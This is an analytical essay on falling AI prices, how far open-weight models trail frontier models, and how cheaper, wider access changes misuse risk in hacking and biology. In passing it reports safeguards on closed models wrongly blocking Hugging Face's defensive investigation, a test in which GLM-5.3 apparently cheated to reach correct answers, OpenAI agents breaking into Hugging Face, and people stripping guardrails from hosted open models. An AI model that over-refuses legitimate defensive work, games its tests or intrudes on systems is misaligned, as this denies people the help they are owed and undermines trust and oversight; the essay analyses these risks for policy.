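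How fast costs fall also depends on the age of the capability. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports Emberson and Roodman's finding that costs fall by about 66% a quarter when a model first reaches a level of performance, but by 32% a quarter two years later. Those rates are equivalent to falls of about 75-fold and 5-fold a year. Estimates of the rate of decline will therefore be much higher if they mostly cover recent breakthroughs than if they cover older abilities.

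This doesn't fully reconcile Zhu with the others. He also tracked the cheapest model above a fixed level of capability, and its price per token fell by only 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. He covers a different period, which ends in the month when OpenAI made its largest price cut. His index did not fall between January and July 2026.

Zhu acknowledges that his figure is uncertain, and reports that other reasonable ways of handling measurement error and choosing benchmarks give falls of between 29% and 59% a year. Results on six of the ten benchmarks that link old models to new ones suggest that some models were trained on the answers. Leaving those six out hardly changes the ranking of models, but it changes the gaps between them, which the price index depends on. The other estimates also rely on benchmarks, so the same problem could distort them.

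### Why a cheaper token can mean a dearer task

Customers pay for tokens but want finished work. If a model uses n_in tokens of input and n_out tokens of output per attempt, at prices p_in and p_out, and succeeds in a share r of attempts, the average cost of a finished task is

(p_in × n_in + p_out × n_out) / r.

A price per token covers only p_in and p_out. If the airline replaces a chatbot that uses 500 tokens per customer with an agent that uses 20,000, and the price per token falls tenfold in the meantime, it will pay four times as much per customer. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that running an agent-based process could cost over five times as much by 2028, even though models are becoming more efficient.

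The cost of a task can also fall by more than the price per token. Lazarevič reports in *AI měla zdražit. Místo toho začíná cenová válka* that tokens from Claude Opus 5.5 cost 20% less than those from Opus 5, while Anthropic says a typical task costs about 40% less. The newer model needs fewer tokens, and Anthropic cut the price of rereading stored text by 60%.

The UK's AI Security Institute published costs of both kinds in July 2026. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier Claude models on hacking tests.

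| Models compared | Cost of a run of 100 million tokens | Cost per task that both always solved |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 and $1.19 (71 times) | $12.50 and $0.28 (45 times) |
| Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 | $85 and $46 (1.8 times) | $15.17 and $6.12 (2.5 times) |

DeepSeek's advantage is smaller per task than per token, which suggests that its model used more tokens than Opus 4.5 to do the same work. GLM-5.2 seems to have used fewer than Opus 4.6. Both inferences are rough, because the two kinds of test may have involved different mixtures of input and output.

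Nobody yet has a good index of the price per task across the whole market. The first version of Zhu's paper, from August 2026, reported a result for completed tasks, but he withdrew it in November because his data couldn't establish it. He had a single measurement of how many tokens each model used, from July or August 2026, and had to assume the number was the same in every earlier month. All his estimates were compatible with either a rise or a fall in the price per task. He also says his data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's study, so he can't test their 13-fold figure.

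### How far followers are behind

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it found that the best open-weight models were on average three months, or about 7 points on the index, behind the best models of any kind. In May 2026, it put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points, which is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. On this measure, open-weight models have kept pace with the leaders without narrowing the gap.

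AISI found a lag of 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also ran longer tests, including a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the leading models even when it was released. The 4 to 7 month range therefore understates V4-Pro's lag on long attacks, though AISI treats the longer tests as weaker evidence because it ran fewer of them.

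Later results make it doubtful that the gap in hacking ability is closing. AISI had warned that it couldn't tell from its figures whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart then tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October the best open-weight model for hacking was GLM-5.3, which was 6 to 7 months behind on Epoch AI's own index.

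If followers are always four months behind the leading companies, every capability the leaders have today will soon be available elsewhere, but the leaders will still be ahead. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the leaders' performance within a year.

How far open models lag on benchmarks may be a poor guide to how well they do useful work, since developers can train models to do well on well-known tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that caused a sensation in January 2025. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are different because these models can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic a lot of money.

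### How capabilities spread

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. They can store a model's parameters less precisely so that it needs less memory, or train a smaller model to do what a larger one does. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that such improvements increase efficiency about 3-fold a year. They looked only at open-weight models, to exclude the effect of changing competition, and then adjusted for cheaper hardware. If the total fall in price is 5-fold to 10-fold a year, hardware and competition together account for a further factor of roughly 2 to 3.

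Open release adds suppliers more directly, because once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to the same model. The venture capital firm a16z gives this as one reason for falling prices, since competition among low-cost hosts shrinks profit margins. These hosts don't have to recover the cost of training, which the developer has already paid.

Followers can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and fine-tuning their own model on its answers. This saves them much of the work of discovering what good answers look like, but they can copy only the answers they can get. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind on exploits. Followers may have few examples to learn from because the leading companies' safeguards block requests to write exploits. If so, safeguards on a public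 product also slow the spread of this capability to other companies' models.

### Are the suppliers interchangeable?

Some buyers can switch models easily, as Intercom did with those behind Fin. But switching often takes work, even between models from the same company. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* warns programmers that Fable 5.2 rejects some settings that their existing software may use. Models also have different strengths. In Anthropic's own results, Fable 5.2 is Anthropic's best model on almost everything, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon beats it at automating office work, 53.9% to 51.4%, and costs half as much at its regular price.

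Zhu's data cover 86 providers and 3,208 models, but far fewer providers sell models at the level of Fable 5.2. The main ones are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The evidence on price is harder to interpret. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) found that input to the most expensive model cost 15,000 times as much as input to the cheapest, but these are very different products, so the comparison proves little. Zhu notes that earlier research on OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud found wide price differences between models of similar capability. This is more telling, because buyers in a commodity market would abandon the expensive models.

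The leading companies do respond to competition. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Luna in June 2026 at $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, then cut both prices by 80% on 30 July. Woolf notes that without the cut, DeepSeek V4 Pro would have offered better value on OpenAI's own chart. OpenAI is unlikely to have cut its costs by 80% in five weeks, so either the original price was well above cost or the new one is below it.

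By November, Luna's successor cost $0.10 and $0.50. Anthropic cut the price of its top public model from $10 and $50 to $8 and $40 when it released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at the same price eight days later. Matching prices show that the companies watch each other, but not that either price is close to cost.

In the wider market, EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price customers paid per token fell by 39% in a month. On OpenRouter, however, 83% of models kept the same price throughout November, and the price changes included 129 cuts and 123 rises. The two sources may not cover the same customers, but together they suggest that average prices fell mainly because people moved to cheaper models. That would fit Zhu's finding that prices fall when new models arrive.

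Put together, the evidence gives a different answer for each level of capability.

| Capability | Can buyers switch without loss? | Are there many suppliers? | Is the price close to cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, summarising and simple questions | Mostly | Yes | Probably, where several companies host the same model |
| Coding and agent work at the level of late 2025 | Partly, with changes to the harness | A growing number | Unclear |
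| The hardest work that the newest models can do | Often not | A few | Probably well above the cost of running the model |
| Writing exploits at the level of Mythos | No | Very few, and only for vetted customers | Unclear, and price isn't the main obstacle |

Only simple text work clearly comes close to meeting all three conditions. Ordinary coding is moving in that direction.

### What remains scarce

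The newest capabilities are getting more expensive to use, even as older ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the leading models on benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and did more reasoning. The cost of training a leading language model has also grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Hindustan Times. A company needs far more money to compete in developing new capabilities than to copy last year's.

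Some capabilities are scarce because their developers restrict access to them. Mythos 5.2 has the same list price as Fable 5.2, but only companies that Anthropic has verified can use Mythos directly.

Computing capacity is also limited, so a rival could download an open-weight model in an afternoon and still be unable to serve millions of customers. EconoTimes reports that chip rental prices rose in November while token prices were falling. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* notes that demand for chips still exceeds supply, although the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. It also estimates that a major Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee. Leading developers book capacity years ahead. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes Anthropic's agreements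 to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029.

Distribution is the other advantage that a follower can't easily copy. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Claude through their cloud services, so an airline that already uses one of them can add Claude without finding a new supplier. A small developer with an equally good model would have to persuade the airline to buy from a company it doesn't know.

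### What the leaders' revenue shows

Anthropic has grown extremely quickly, which one might not expect if the leading models were already commodities. It published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October as a step towards selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* gives its revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026.

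Rapid revenue growth by itself is weak evidence against commoditisation, because revenue also rises when people use much more of a cheap product. In EconoTimes' figures for November, for example, customers used 79% more tokens but spent only 8% more because the average price fell.

Comparing what customers pay for different models is more informative. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* cites figures from Vercel, a platform for software developers. Open models processed over half of Vercel's text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, but Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of the spending. If both figures cover the same month, Anthropic's customers paid on average nearly twice as much per token as everyone else, or more. They evidently didn't think the cheaper models would do the same job.

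Anthropic's costs also suggest that its models aren't commodities, at least if cost means the cost of serving customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that computing took 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026. That seems to include training new models as well as running existing ones. If so, customers paid at least 1.8 times what Anthropic spent on the computing needed to serve them. Its prices were therefore well above the cost of answering one more question, but slightly too low to cover all the costs of running the business, which left an operating loss of $693 million. A seller of a true commodity couldn't charge that much more than the cost of serving a customer, because a rival with the same model would undercut it.

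This advantage seems short-lived for any particular model. Yeni Şafak reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter. This is partly because customers upgrade when a new version comes out, but it also means that Anthropic earns most of its money from models that open-weight developers have had little time to match. Its quarter-on-quarter growth slowed from 145% to 45%, and the company warned investors that the differences between advanced models may narrow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company will lose to its rivals unless it can use its own models to build better ones.

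## How cheap and widely available capability changes the risk

When a capability becomes a commodity, more people can use it to do harm and more people can use it to prevent harm, though most will do neither. A rough formula helps to keep these effects apart. The expected harm from a capability in a year is

N × q × s × H,

where N is the number of people who can get the capability, q is the share of them who try to do harm with it, s is the chance that they succeed, and H is the average harm when they do. Lower prices and new suppliers raise N almost by definition. Their effect on the other terms is harder to predict. The people a price cut brings in may be less skilled or less malicious than those who already had access, and good defences lower s and H for everyone.

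### More actors and stronger leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how capabilities can spread while the leading companies stay ahead. In their model, the performance a developer gets depends on how much it invests in computing power. As chips get cheaper and algorithms more efficient, a fixed level of performance needs a smaller investment each year, which they call the access effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A fixed investment also buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. They adapted both ideas from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which analysed what happens when models need less data.

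The same improvement that lets a small company match last year's best model usually gives the largest companies an even better one. For example, Kimi K3 was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but still significantly worse than the newest leading models in an assessment by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Pilz and colleagues conclude that the companies that spend the most on computing will usually be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities, so overseeing those companies can address the worst risks for a time.

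How soon others gain a dangerous capability depends on whether they have to train their own model or can download one. Suppose a model with such a capability costs $100 million to train, and the cost falls threefold each year. A company with $10 million could afford to train its own after about two years, and a group with $100,000 after just over six. If the first developer releases the model's weights, anyone with the hardware to run it can use the capability that day.

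Pilz and colleagues also describe cases in which the leaders' advantage disappears or never exists. Software for reading handwritten digits has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing and everyone else can catch up. Some dangerous abilities may also come from small specialised models. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3. A developer that tests carelessly may also discover what its model can do only after the public has it.

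### The least careful adequate supplier

As defined earlier, R(P, A) is the highest success actor A could achieve through product P. An actor who can choose between products can achieve the maximum of R over all of them. Only adequate suppliers, those whose models are good enough for the task, matter here, because a weak model is little use to an attacker even if it never refuses.

Suppose ten adequate suppliers each refuse a certain harmful request 95% of the time. If their refusals are independent, all ten refuse with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so at least one accepts in about 40% of cases. Independence is a strong assumption, because developers train on similar data and copy one another's methods, and several of the ten may host the same weights. If all ten always gave the same response, at least one would accept in only 5% of cases.

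Differences between suppliers matter more than their number. Suppose nine of the ten refuse 99.9% of the time and the last refuses only 20% of the time. On the same assumption, someone who asks all ten would succeed 80.2% of the time. Making the nine careful suppliers perfect would lower this only to 80.0%.

Suppliers of capable models differ in how well their safeguards work. CAISI found that the safeguards on GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, allowed it to help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those on the American models it was compared with. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models, but CAISI notes that anyone who hosts such a model can get around its safeguards. Its successor, GLM-5.3, can help with more serious attacks. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports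 that in Anthropic's tests GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits for the engine inside Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Mythos Preview. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes separate tests by the firm Irregular in which GLM-5.3 also succeeded at multi-stage attacks.

Criminals don't always look for the least careful supplier. *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models. This is probably partly because a chat app is much easier to use than a self-hosted model. But the records are also skewed, because a company that runs a closed model can see and report misuse, while nobody monitors a model on a private computer.

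Two security companies, SentinelOne and Censys, spent 293 days scanning the internet for computers running open models through Ollama, a popular tool. Newsmax's *Open-Source AI Models Vulnerable to Criminal Misuse, Researchers Warn* (2026) reports that they found hundreds of cases where someone had deliberately removed a model's guardrails. They could read the system prompts of about a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5% of these could enable harmful activity. These findings are evidence that people could misuse the models, and perhaps that some intended to, but they don't show how much harm anyone did.

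### Cheap attempts

A lower price also lets the same attacker try more often. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attacker can afford ten. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. If the price falls tenfold, the same money buys 100 attempts, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

This also assumes that attempts are independent, and the result changes a great deal if they aren't. If the model can never break into nine out of ten targets, and each attempt on the remaining tenth succeeds 10% of the time, the average success rate is still 1%. But the chance of breaching a randomly chosen target is now 6.5% with ten attempts and about 10% with 100, because extra attempts don't help against targets the model can't breach.

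An attempt also takes human time, which would still be needed even if the computing were free. Kumari describes a test in which a small version of GLM-5.3 combined two known flaws into a working exploit. It took eight hours of computing, which cost $20.40, and 20 minutes of human attention. At that rate, 100 attempts would cost about $2,000 and take 33 hours of somebody's time.

Repeated attempts help most when each failure is only a small setback and is easy to recognise. A hacker can test an exploit on his own copy of a program and discard the exploit if it doesn't work. But a failed intrusion into a bank's network may alert the bank, and a failed laboratory experiment uses up materials and weeks of work.

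### Releases that nobody can reverse

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it can no longer correct a mistake by withdrawing the model. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out that copies spread quickly and that people had already posted thousands of altered versions with the safeguards removed.

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained a version to do harmful things and tested it. The company concluded that the model wasn't substantially more dangerous than those already available. Özcan and colleagues grant that this approach may seem sensible, but object that it depended on OpenAI's internal framework and had no outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without publishing comparable tests.

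Tests before release can also become out of date. C(m, A), the highest success an actor can reach with a model, depends on the harnesses available to that actor, and people keep building better ones. A model that was harmless with the tools available at its release may be harmful two years later, and nobody can take back published weights. But an old model adds little risk once better ones are available or defenders have fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. Keeping weights private isn't complete protection either, since a competitor or a government could steal them.

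### Thin margins

When many suppliers sell the same thing, competition lowers their profits, which may lead them to spend less on safety. If monitoring for misuse costs 2% of revenue, it takes 4% of the profit of a company whose margin before that expense is 50%, but two-thirds of the profit if the margin is 3%. The pressure is probably greatest on companies that host other people's open-weight models, because customers can move to a cheaper host without changing models.

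This is an inference from how markets work, and it needs evidence about what suppliers with different margins spend on safeguards. There are also reasons to doubt it. The leading developers still charge well above the cost of serving customers, so they can afford safeguards on the models that need them most. An airline may also pay extra for a supplier that is less likely to embarrass it. Even Z.ai, which makes the low-priced GLM models, held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

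### Defenders get the same tools

If a model can find a security flaw for a hacker, a hospital can use the same model to find it first. The hospital can also run the model repeatedly at low cost and give it the hospital's own source code, which most attackers lack. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing partly that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Many of the signatories would also gain commercially, since they sell the chips and cloud services that open models run on.

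Hugging Face's experience supports the letter. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems that month, the company's staff tried to investigate with leading closed models. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the safeguards on those models misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Refusals can therefore hinder defenders, even when there are good reasons to refuse strangers.

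Attackers may still have an advantage when defenders have access to the same model. A defender has to find a flaw, write a fix and get everyone to install it, while an attacker needs only one working exploit and one victim who hasn't updated. Publishing the fix can even help the attacker. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed that GLM-5.3 could use security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser, but not yet delivered to users, to work out how to attack the versions people were still using. The model succeeded against six recent releases.

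Attackers may have a larger advantage over defenders in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a poison designed with a somewhat weaker model. They recommend that governments watch for abilities that strongly favour attackers and prepare to restrict them early.

### Time to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, policy researcher Helen Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During this period, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, meaning whatever the best models can currently do, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Governments can try to track the few companies at the frontier. But a fixed capability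 keeps getting cheaper, so restricting it indefinitely would mean watching more and more people.

Toner says a society could use the time, for example, to warn the operators of power and water systems, build new defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA and stockpile protective equipment. She isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these only as a sketch. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) similarly urges governments and companies to treat adaptation as essential alongside changing what models can do.

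How much a buffer helps depends on how long preparation takes. If defenders need w weeks to recognise a new danger and D weeks to put a defence in place, and the capability becomes widely available after L weeks, then the period without protection is

max(0, w + D − L).

Suppose a new model's capabilities become widely available after about four months, or 17 weeks. Testers need four weeks to show that the model can exploit a flaw in hospital software, and the manufacturer needs three more to write a fix. If hospitals install updates once a quarter, some will wait another 13 weeks and be protected only after 20 weeks, three weeks too late. An average hospital waits about half a quarter and is protected in time. Software that updates itself within a fortnight is protected by week nine. But if the defence is a new vaccine factory or a replacement for a power station's control system, four months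 may barely cover the planning.

The lag in hacking ability may be longer than that. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates it at roughly 26 to 30 weeks, which would leave even the slowest hospital six weeks to spare. However, the Firefox experiment shows why a longer lag may not be enough. If an open-weight model can already turn published fixes into attacks, hospitals are at risk once the manufacturer publishes the fix in week seven. A hospital that installs it in week 20 is then exposed for 13 weeks, however far behind the open-weight models are, and only faster installation will shorten that period.

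Defenders have already had one buffer of about this length. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders, through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that these defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues also consider strong at building exploits, followed in August. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's maker, and finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install a fix. Still, defenders got a real head start, and only because Anthropic had restricted access.

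Toner suggests two ways to lengthen a buffer. Developers can delay the wide release of new capabilities, which raises L, or researchers can forecast them better, which lowers w and can even make it negative. In the formula, gaining a week by either method has the same effect as building the defence a week faster. If nobody prepares during a delay, it only postpones the unprotected period. Toner also accepts that AI may advance so quickly, or in so many areas, that no buffer is long enough. She limits her argument to misuse by people because she is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

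### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The argument so far has mostly assumed that access to a capable model brings someone close to causing harm. The best test of that assumption in biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory between June and August 2025. It randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use only the internet, with language models blocked. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers turned off.

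The participants attempted five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they made was harmless and widely used in laboratories. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models gave no detectable advantage on this measure. But with so few successes, the result is very imprecise. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models greatly reducing the chance of success or more than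 doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish. Because the tasks proved much harder than expected, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a further analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggested that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

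Other results also point to a modest benefit. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models reached the step. The models were less useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong reagents. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a pipette or what healthy cells look like.

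This is good evidence that access to mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists within eight weeks. It supports the view of Ng's biologists that much of the difficulty is practical. It also counts against estimating risk from written tests alone, since the same models did well on them. It is weaker evidence about late-2026 models, which may make fewer mistakes with DNA sequences, or about trained biologists, who could recognise a wrong answer.

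The trial also left out factors that could raise or lower the risk. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would stop many people. But they were paid hourly to attend, so the results can't show whether a patient, encouraging assistant would lead more people to try. In the formula at the start of this section, the trial measures s but provides little evidence about q. Some people evidently do try, since Anthropic has banned accounts that, according to CBS News, used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons.

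### The case for many suppliers

Restricting dangerous capabilities to a few companies also creates risks, because those companies and the governments that supervise them gain power over everyone else. When Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June 2026, businesses that relied on it had to wait or find another model. The power to withdraw a model protects the public if the model is dangerous, but it also lets one company, or a government pressuring it, interrupt many people's work.

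When there are several suppliers, customers can leave one for another. According to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*, the bank Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and says this cut its coding costs by 90%. AISI notes that an organisation that runs an open-weight model itself can also keep its data private, and that no supplier can change or retire the model.

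Open weights also let outsiders inspect a model. Some safety research, including some of AISI's own, is possible only with the weights. With more independent researchers examining a model, they may find flaws that the developer missed or preferred not to publish. But most developers of open-weight models keep their training data and code secret, which limits what outsiders can inspect. Flaws are also easier to fix in a hosted model than in thousands of downloaded copies.

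Restrictions are also hard to enforce. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an international treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Inspectors could at least monitor enriched uranium, a physical material the weapons depend on. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion. She thinks a permanent ban on widely useful AI capabilities would become similarly invasive and would still fail. This is a strong argument against permanent restrictions, but a much weaker one against a delay of some months, which she supports.

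Wide access reduces the power of the leading companies less than it seems to. Because of the performance effect, customers may have many suppliers for last year's capabilities but only two or three for this year's. Pilz and colleagues point out that in contests such as financial trading or litigation, even a small lead over an opponent can bring most of the reward. Someone who controls the best model could therefore remain very powerful even when good models are widely available.

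### Which risks rise and which fall

Applied to particular risks, these considerations give different answers.

| Risk | As the capability spreads | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Spam, fraud and simple malware | Rises | Attempts are cheap, and many models are adequate |
| Being unable to withdraw a dangerous model | Rises with open release | Nobody can recall the weights |
| Dependence on one supplier | Falls | Customers can switch or run their own model |
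| Flaws that outsiders can't investigate | Falls with open release | Independent researchers can examine the weights |
| Dominance of the leading developers | Falls only partly | The leaders improve too |
| Attacks on software | Depends on defences | Users must install fixes before attackers use the flaws |
| Biological attacks by novices | Probably rises, by an uncertain amount | Models help with knowledge more than with practice, and defences are slow to build |

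Software and biology differ mainly in how easily a defence spreads. Copying a software fix to a million computers costs almost nothing, so defenders can benefit from cheap capability nearly as fast as attackers. A vaccine has to go through trials, factories and clinics, and even a perfect model would remove only some of those delays, so restricting access is more valuable in biology than in most of cybersecurity.

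Software defences also spread unevenly. A large bank with its own security team may install a fix the same day, while a small clinic may still be running an unsupported version years later, and attackers can search for such clinics. The risk from a cheap exploit therefore depends more on how many organisations never install the fix than on how quickly the best defenders do.

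## The argument that someone else would supply it anyway

Suppose a developer is about to release an open-weight model that can write exploits, and a rival already offers one that is nearly as good. The developer may argue that an equivalent capability is available elsewhere, or soon will be, so withholding its own model would change nothing. On this argument, the release adds no risk and nobody can blame the company for it.

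This argument combines the factual claim that the world would be about as dangerous without the release with the moral claim that someone who makes no difference to a harm isn't to blame for it. Evidence about rivals and attackers can support or refute the factual claim. The moral claim needs a separate defence, because a getaway driver is still to blame even if the gang had another driver ready. A release can also add risk without anyone being to blame, if a careful developer couldn't have foreseen the danger. Courts have their own tests of causation, which don't always match either claim.

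### Measuring what a release adds

The factual claim is usually framed in terms of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what people could already do with existing tools. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed this framing in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). Many earlier studies had shown that an open-weight model could help with something harmful, but not whether people could already do the same thing with a search engine or a closed model. The paper sets out six steps for assessing marginal risk.

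1. Specify the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence of what open models add despite those defences.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The marginal risk differs between harms. Kapoor and colleagues judged it to be low at the time for automated searches for software flaws, but thought open models were already adding considerably to the number of sexual images made without the subject's consent. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration also used marginal risk later that year when it advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not yet restrict them. OpenAI made a similar comparison before releasing gpt-oss.

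These judgements go out of date. The 2024 judgement on software flaws was about models far weaker than GLM-5.3. The baseline in the second step also changes whenever anyone releases a model, which is a serious weakness.

### What the companies have written

Developers have since written comparisons with their rivals into their safety policies. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

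Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Version 3.4 (2026), the July update, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It reasons that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

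The policy lets Anthropic defend a decision to go ahead partly by arguing that its own models add relatively little to the risk from everyone else's. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic relies on this argument, its risk report must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of its rivals, explain how the comparison affected the decision, and describe the benefits of continuing and Anthropic's efforts to secure regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve these reports. When the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company, must approve them too.

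Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls "highly capable" models. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches their overall reduction of risk. Neither promise covers a rival that is close behind and careless, which is the case the replaceability argument is about. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in that case.

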